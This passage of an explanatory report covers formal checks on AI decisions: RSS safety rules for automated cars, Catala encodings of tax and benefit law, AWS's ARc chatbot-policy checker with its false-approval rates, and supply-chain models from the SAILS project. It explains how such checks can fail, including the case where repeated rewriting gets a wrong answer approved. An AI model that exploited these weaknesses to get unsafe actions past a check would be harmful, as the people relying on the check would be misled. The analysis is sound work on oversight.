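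The new rules rely less on formal benchmarks than Regulation 157 does. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on strict pass/fail tests. A proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may define it with a driver model or another method, and must explain their choice.

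This avoids writing another faulty model into law, but it also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check. Collision Repair Mag quotes Wallace, of the American group Consumer Reports, as objecting that a comparison with a human driver needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". Both concerns are reasonable, and a published model validated on crashes and near-crashes would address them better than either the old annex or a method that each company picks for itself.

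The requirement for credible simulators is harder to meet because a simulator validated for one version of the driving software may not be valid for the next, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017. Suppose a simulator predicts the first version's accident rate perfectly, but the next version occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers do not react to it as real ones would, the simulator will miss the resulting accidents. A simulator therefore needs fresh validation when the software changes in ways that affect other people's behaviour. Testing on the road instead would take about 30 billion miles to confirm a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again after a change to the software.

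### Lawbreakers, sensor errors and caution

All these guarantees assume that other people mostly obey the rules, and they often don't. In RSS, the front car might brake at 10 m/s², above the limit of 8. A car that kept the 24-metre gap and brakes at 6 m/s² will then hit it at about 28 km/h. A car that kept the 43-metre gap can also brake at 6 m/s², although its gap was calculated for braking at only 4, and it will stop with 14 metres to spare. Cautious parameters therefore also give some protection against people who break the rules.

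Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a check that guarded against every illegal act by other road users would never let the car drive, and that their fifth rule still requires the car to avoid a crash when it can. Regulation 157 contains almost the same requirement. Their reply is a fair answer to the question of blame, but for a passenger, a promise that the car will not cause an accident is much weaker than a promise that it will not have one.

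Sensor errors are a more serious problem, because they can make the car itself cause a collision. A safety margin can cover small errors. If the car ahead is travelling at 19 metres a second and the sensors report 20, for example, the calculated gap is about 2.4 metres too short. But if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the check will approve a path straight through that person.

The RSS proposal relies on at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. If each makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. But if only 1% of the errors have a shared cause, such as fog or low sun, the joint failure rate is about 300 times higher. Xia found the same kind of common-cause failure when an AI and its gate relied on the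 same grid records.

New designs make it harder to keep the check independent of the AI. Some companies now use a single AI model to turn camera images into steering. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider requirements for such systems, because their decisions are opaque and accidents are difficult to investigate. A check can treat the AI as a black box, but it needs its own list of nearby road users, and a single model may not produce one. The manufacturer would then have to add a separate perception system for the check.

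Excessive caution causes problems beyond delay. A car that leaves 43 metres in dense traffic encourages other drivers to cut in, and each time it has to drop back. If a false detection triggers the fail-safe stop, the car brakes hard without a compelling reason, which German law forbids. Because of such problems, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness one of the three goals of RSS, and they reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust.

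The new UN regulation also covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that an automated car may still join a motorway from a ramp or slow down for traffic lights, even though others then have to change speed. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the regulation just by widening every margin in its check, because a car that keeps stopping for no good reason could also fail.

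## Laws, company policies and supply procedures turned into logic

Many written rules are closer to calculations than traffic law, which leaves much to the driver's judgement. A tax code, a refund policy or a vaccine storage procedure mostly sets out who may do or receive what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Like clinical guidelines, such rules can serve as a specification for checking an AI's answer or action.

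Most of the evidence comes from taxes, benefits and customer service, where a mistake usually costs money. The safety-critical project in this section, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has not yet reported how well a working check performs.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Suppose a medicines distributor's policy lets drivers deliver any batch of vaccine except one that has been outside the range of 2 to 8 °C, unless a quality assessor has cleared that batch.

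The model needs three yes-or-no variables: *excursion*, *cleared* and *deliverable*. A definition connects the first to measurements: *excursion* is true if any reading is below 2 or above 8 °C. This already settles something the policy leaves open, since one minute at 8.1 °C now counts. The rules then have a default (a batch is deliverable), an exception (not after an excursion) and an exception to the exception (unless the assessor cleared it). Together they amount to:

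*deliverable* if and only if there was no *excursion* or the batch is *cleared*.

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that none exist. To check an AI's claim that a driver may deliver a batch, the solver runs two searches over situations that fit the rules and the known facts. One looks for a situation in which the claim is true, and the other looks for a situation in which it is false.

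| Known facts | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 11 °C; assessor cleared it | Yes | No | Valid |
| Reached 11 °C; assessor did not clear it | No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Reached 11 °C; no word from an assessor | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Reached 11 °C and never left the range | No | No | The facts conflict |

A gate should release the delivery only in the first case. In the third, the solver found two situations that differ in whether the assessor cleared the batch, so that is the question to ask. The fourth needs its own verdict because contradictory facts imply every statement, including the claim.

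The programmer has to specify in the model which rule takes priority, as with conflicting clinical guidelines. If the programmer writes only "after an excursion, the batch is not deliverable" and "if cleared, the batch is deliverable", the solver reports the ordinary batch in the first row as impossible.

### Catala: code beside the legal text

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) observe in *Catala* that statutes give the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes pages later, whereas programmers usually list special cases first. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, deals with this mismatch.

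Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the gain free of income tax. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. In the programming language Catala, the programmer defines the limit as $250,000 and marks the $500,000 definition as an *exception*, which takes priority whenever its conditions hold. If two definitions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of picking one, because either the programmer made a mistake or the law itself is flawed.

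A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together. The programmer writes the code for each paragraph directly below its text, and the lawyer reviews it along the way. A single sentence of Section 121 can require several decisions. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for two of the past five years. The team had to establish that a year here means 365 days, as a tax regulation specifies, and that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not coincide.

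Merigoux and colleagues also proved that a central step in turning Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. The proof leaves out some features of the language. It also doesn't cover the translation of the statute into Catala, so whether the two match still depends on the lawyer and the programmer.

### Errors in official programs and in the law

Mistakes in such programs can do serious harm even though they don't directly endanger anyone's safety. Merigoux and colleagues mention a French military pay system that sent some families three cents.

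The team tested Catala on French family benefits, which are defined in 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. They compared their program with the government's online simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences. When they read the simulator's source code, however, they found that it wrongly applied the income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, who are exempt. The test cases had missed this error because none of them covered that combination of conditions. The simulator's developers corrected it.

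Housing benefits were a larger job. They reach more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). Merigoux reports in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (2022) that the law filled 106 pages and the program 7,000 lines. A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. This time they found errors in the law itself. An executive order gave one amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and omitted a table of figures that the calculation needed. The government corrected both errors in July 2022.

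A faithful translation would have reproduced the €459. The team caught it because someone who knew the subject read every line, which automatic translation would not guarantee.

By 2024 the housing program had grown to 19,655 lines. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs by solving for inputs that make the program take new paths. This would help test rare combinations, such as the overseas families. The tool can reveal a crash or a conflict between two definitions, but a person still has to know the right amount to spot a wrong one.

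### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first released in November 2025) explains how it works.

A language model divides the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The system then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. Each variable keeps an English description so that the system can later match the words of a question to it. People can read the rules in structured English, run test questions and correct mistakes before the policy model is used.

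When the chatbot answers a question, ARc translates the exchange into premises and a conclusion. For "You can deliver the batch because the assessor cleared it", the premise is *cleared* and the conclusion is *deliverable*. If this translation is wrong, the solver will check the wrong claim, so ARc has three language models translate the exchange separately. A solver then counts how many translations support the same claim. It matches "neither late nor damaged" with "not late and not damaged" because they are logically equivalent. By default, ARc reports the text as ambiguous unless all three translations agree. If they do, the solver tests the agreed claim against the policy model and returns a verdict like those in the vaccine table.

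The agreement test catches mistakes that differ from one language model to another. If all three models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, the test misses the mistake. The test also can't detect a wrong rule in the policy model, because all three translations rely on it.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, some step went wrong. The researchers tried this on two Texas codes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife. The test can miss an exception dropped in the first translation, because the English made from that formula will lack the exception too, and the second formula can then match the first.

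### False approvals and unconfirmed answers

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about 59 policy documents, running each three times. Two-thirds of the answers were valid. The researchers made most of the others by altering valid ones, for example by removing a condition. Nobody had corrected the policy models beforehand.

| Method | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers confirmed |
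|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 1.8% (10 of 558) | 14.9% (169 of 1,131) |
| ARc, two of three agree | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| ARc, a single translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language models judge the answer directly and all agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses logic | 0.2% | 6.6% |

At its default setting, ARc had an unsafe acceptance rate of 1.8% and failed to confirm 85.1% of the valid answers. The paper's headline figure, "99% soundness", is less informative because it is based on false approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions, including those on valid answers. A check that approved nothing would therefore score 100%.

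Compared with a single translation, the agreement test removed a larger share of ARc's false approvals (63%) than of its correct ones (47%). With only one translation, ARc did about as well as three language models that read the policy and judged the answer without any logic, so most of its advantage on this test came from repeating the translation.

How far a user can trust an approval also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. At these rates, about 0.6% of ARc's approvals will be wrong if 95% of the answers are valid, and about 11% will be wrong if only half are.

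An and colleagues regard an unconfirmed answer as a deferral, not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass it to a person. Using policies from six businesses, they had a language model rewrite rejected answers using ARc's feedback. The share that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. This makes the service much more useful, but it also gives wrong answers more chances to be approved. In a related experiment with up to ten rounds, ARc eventually approved an answer to one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the source text.

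Correcting the policy model helps in a different way. In Ryanair's refund policy, a general rule denies refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated. A later passage makes an exception for passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation missed this exception, so ARc marked a correct answer about such a passenger as impossible. After people spent several hours correcting the model, ARc confirmed 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and approved none of the 18 invalid ones, down from two. With so few invalid answers, ARc could have approved none even if its true rate of approving them were as high as 15%. In addition, about two-thirds of the test questions had been used in making the corrections.

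The translations take 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which is acceptable for a refund or a shipping order but far too slow for a car's brakes.

### How unwritten knowledge enters a model

Written rules describe only part of how most organisations work. The SAILS project, which the software company HASH leads with funding from ARIA, studies how to make AI safe for pharmaceutical supply chains. In 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that much of the logic behind decisions, including when people may bend a rule, exists only in experts' heads.

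HASH worked with the University of Oxford and others to build a library of supply-chain processes and turn them into mathematical models. Its post for Ink & Switch explains why it chose Petri nets, which represent a process as places and tokens that move between them when events occur. For the vaccine policy, each batch is a token. A reading above 8 °C moves it from *in transit* to *quarantine*, and the assessor's clearance moves it to *ready*. Only a *ready* batch can move to *delivered*. A program can follow every possible sequence of events and prove that no batch gets from quarantine to a patient without clearance. In HASH's version, tokens also carry properties that change continuously and partly at random, such as temperature and remaining shelf life.

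Suppose a planner tells an interviewer that, during shortages, the company sends stock to a regional warehouse before the quality review is finished. HASH lists shipping during desk-based reviews among the riskier responses to a disruption. The vaccine model has no place for such a batch, so a gate based on it would block the shipment, even if shipping early saved a hospital two days of waiting. The modeller could add a place called *held at warehouse*, which a batch can leave only after clearance. A careless modeller might instead add a direct route from quarantine to delivery, and the gate would let unreviewed vaccine reach patients.

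An interview can't establish whether the practice is a sensible exception or a bad habit that managers would stop if they knew about it. Once the practice is in the model, the gate will allow it every time, so someone responsible for quality has to decide which it is.

Interviews also take a long time to reveal everything that matters. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), chief executive Dei Vilkinsons describes processes that look like 10 steps but may contain 50 steps and 20 branches. Ciaran Morinan, the chief technology officer, adds that people can use a word such as "model" or "specification" for some time before they notice they mean different things by it. Records can fill some of the gaps. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* points to process mining, which derives a model from data about past events. HASH also plans a stage in which people approve or reject an AI's recommendations and the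 system logs their reasons. Those reasons would reveal exceptions nobody thought to mention.

SAILS has so far produced models, use cases and draft safety rules, but no measured rates of unsafe acceptance or false rejection. It planned pilots with companies for 2026. Its prototypes use synthetic data, which HASH acknowledges cannot replace a company's own data for validation. Some of the draft rules are too vague to check. One forbids any action that increases the risk of a temperature excursion, but doesn't specify a baseline. If a port closes, every remaining route may be riskier than the original one, and a strict reading would then forbid shipping the vaccine by any of them.

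### Ambiguity and discretion

An and colleagues give an example in which a solver corrects a chatbot, but the result depends on the words "final expense". A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them cuts the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". The chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough.

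Without credits the visit costs $35.75, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver found a cheaper option, which is to take the smaller discount, for a price of $38.13, and cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9. The total with tax is $35.34.

This calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If "the final expense" means the price of admission before credits, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. Both readings are reasonable, and only the park can say which it meant.

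*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes certifying a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. If both readings of the tax rule are admissible, a formula for either could pass, so the certificate would not settle whether the visitor can enter. A more cautious checker would approve an answer only if it is valid under both readings. It would confirm that a senior with $40 can enter and refer the senior with $35.40 to the ticket office.

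Other wording is left open on purpose, because the organisation wants a person to decide. The vaccine model doesn't check the assessor's judgement, only that an assessor has cleared the batch, and the AI must not be able to record that clearance itself. When a whole rule depends on judgement, logic can check little of it, and the introductory book for Catala urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

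### Who approves the formal version

Programmers who turn law into code often settle open questions without being asked. According to Merigoux and colleagues, programmers in French agencies write code from lawyers' detailed instructions, often without consulting the statute. The instructions are often ambiguous, and programmers spend hours on the phone to the lawyers. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefits, identifies three kinds of choice that developers made unnoticed: they were imprecise, they simplified, or they made parts of the law invisible. Such choices can change what a claimant receives, which ministries and courts normally decide.

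Whoever is responsible for a decision should therefore have the authority to approve the rule that governs it. For the vaccine policy, this is the head of quality, not the logistics planner or the software supplier. But their approval provides little assurance if they can't follow the model. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a piece of Catala code with a planted error, a reversed comparison sign. After ten minutes of reading and a 15-minute discussion, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of those seven had missed the error. The students were French, the law was American and none of them had programmed before, so experienced tax lawyers might do much better.

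The task is harder when documents are long. ARc turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules, more than a busy manager is likely to read carefully. Better summaries can help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in plain language which requests a cloud-computing access policy allows, and measures how closely the description matches the policy. On the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, the tool raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%. Access policies are already written in a formal language, so the reviewers did not also have to compare them with a legal text.

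Approval must be repeated when the rules change. Merigoux notes that tax and benefit law changes every year, and the programs that apply it stay in use for decades, according to a talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference. Keeping the code beside the text shows which lines an amendment affects. A solver can also search for a case that the old and new versions treat differently. If the distributor widened its temperature range to 2–10 °C, the solver might return an uncleared batch that had reached 9 °C, and the head of quality could confirm that drivers should now deliver it. The distributor would have to keep the old version, because anyone investigating last year's deliveries needs the rule that applied at the time.
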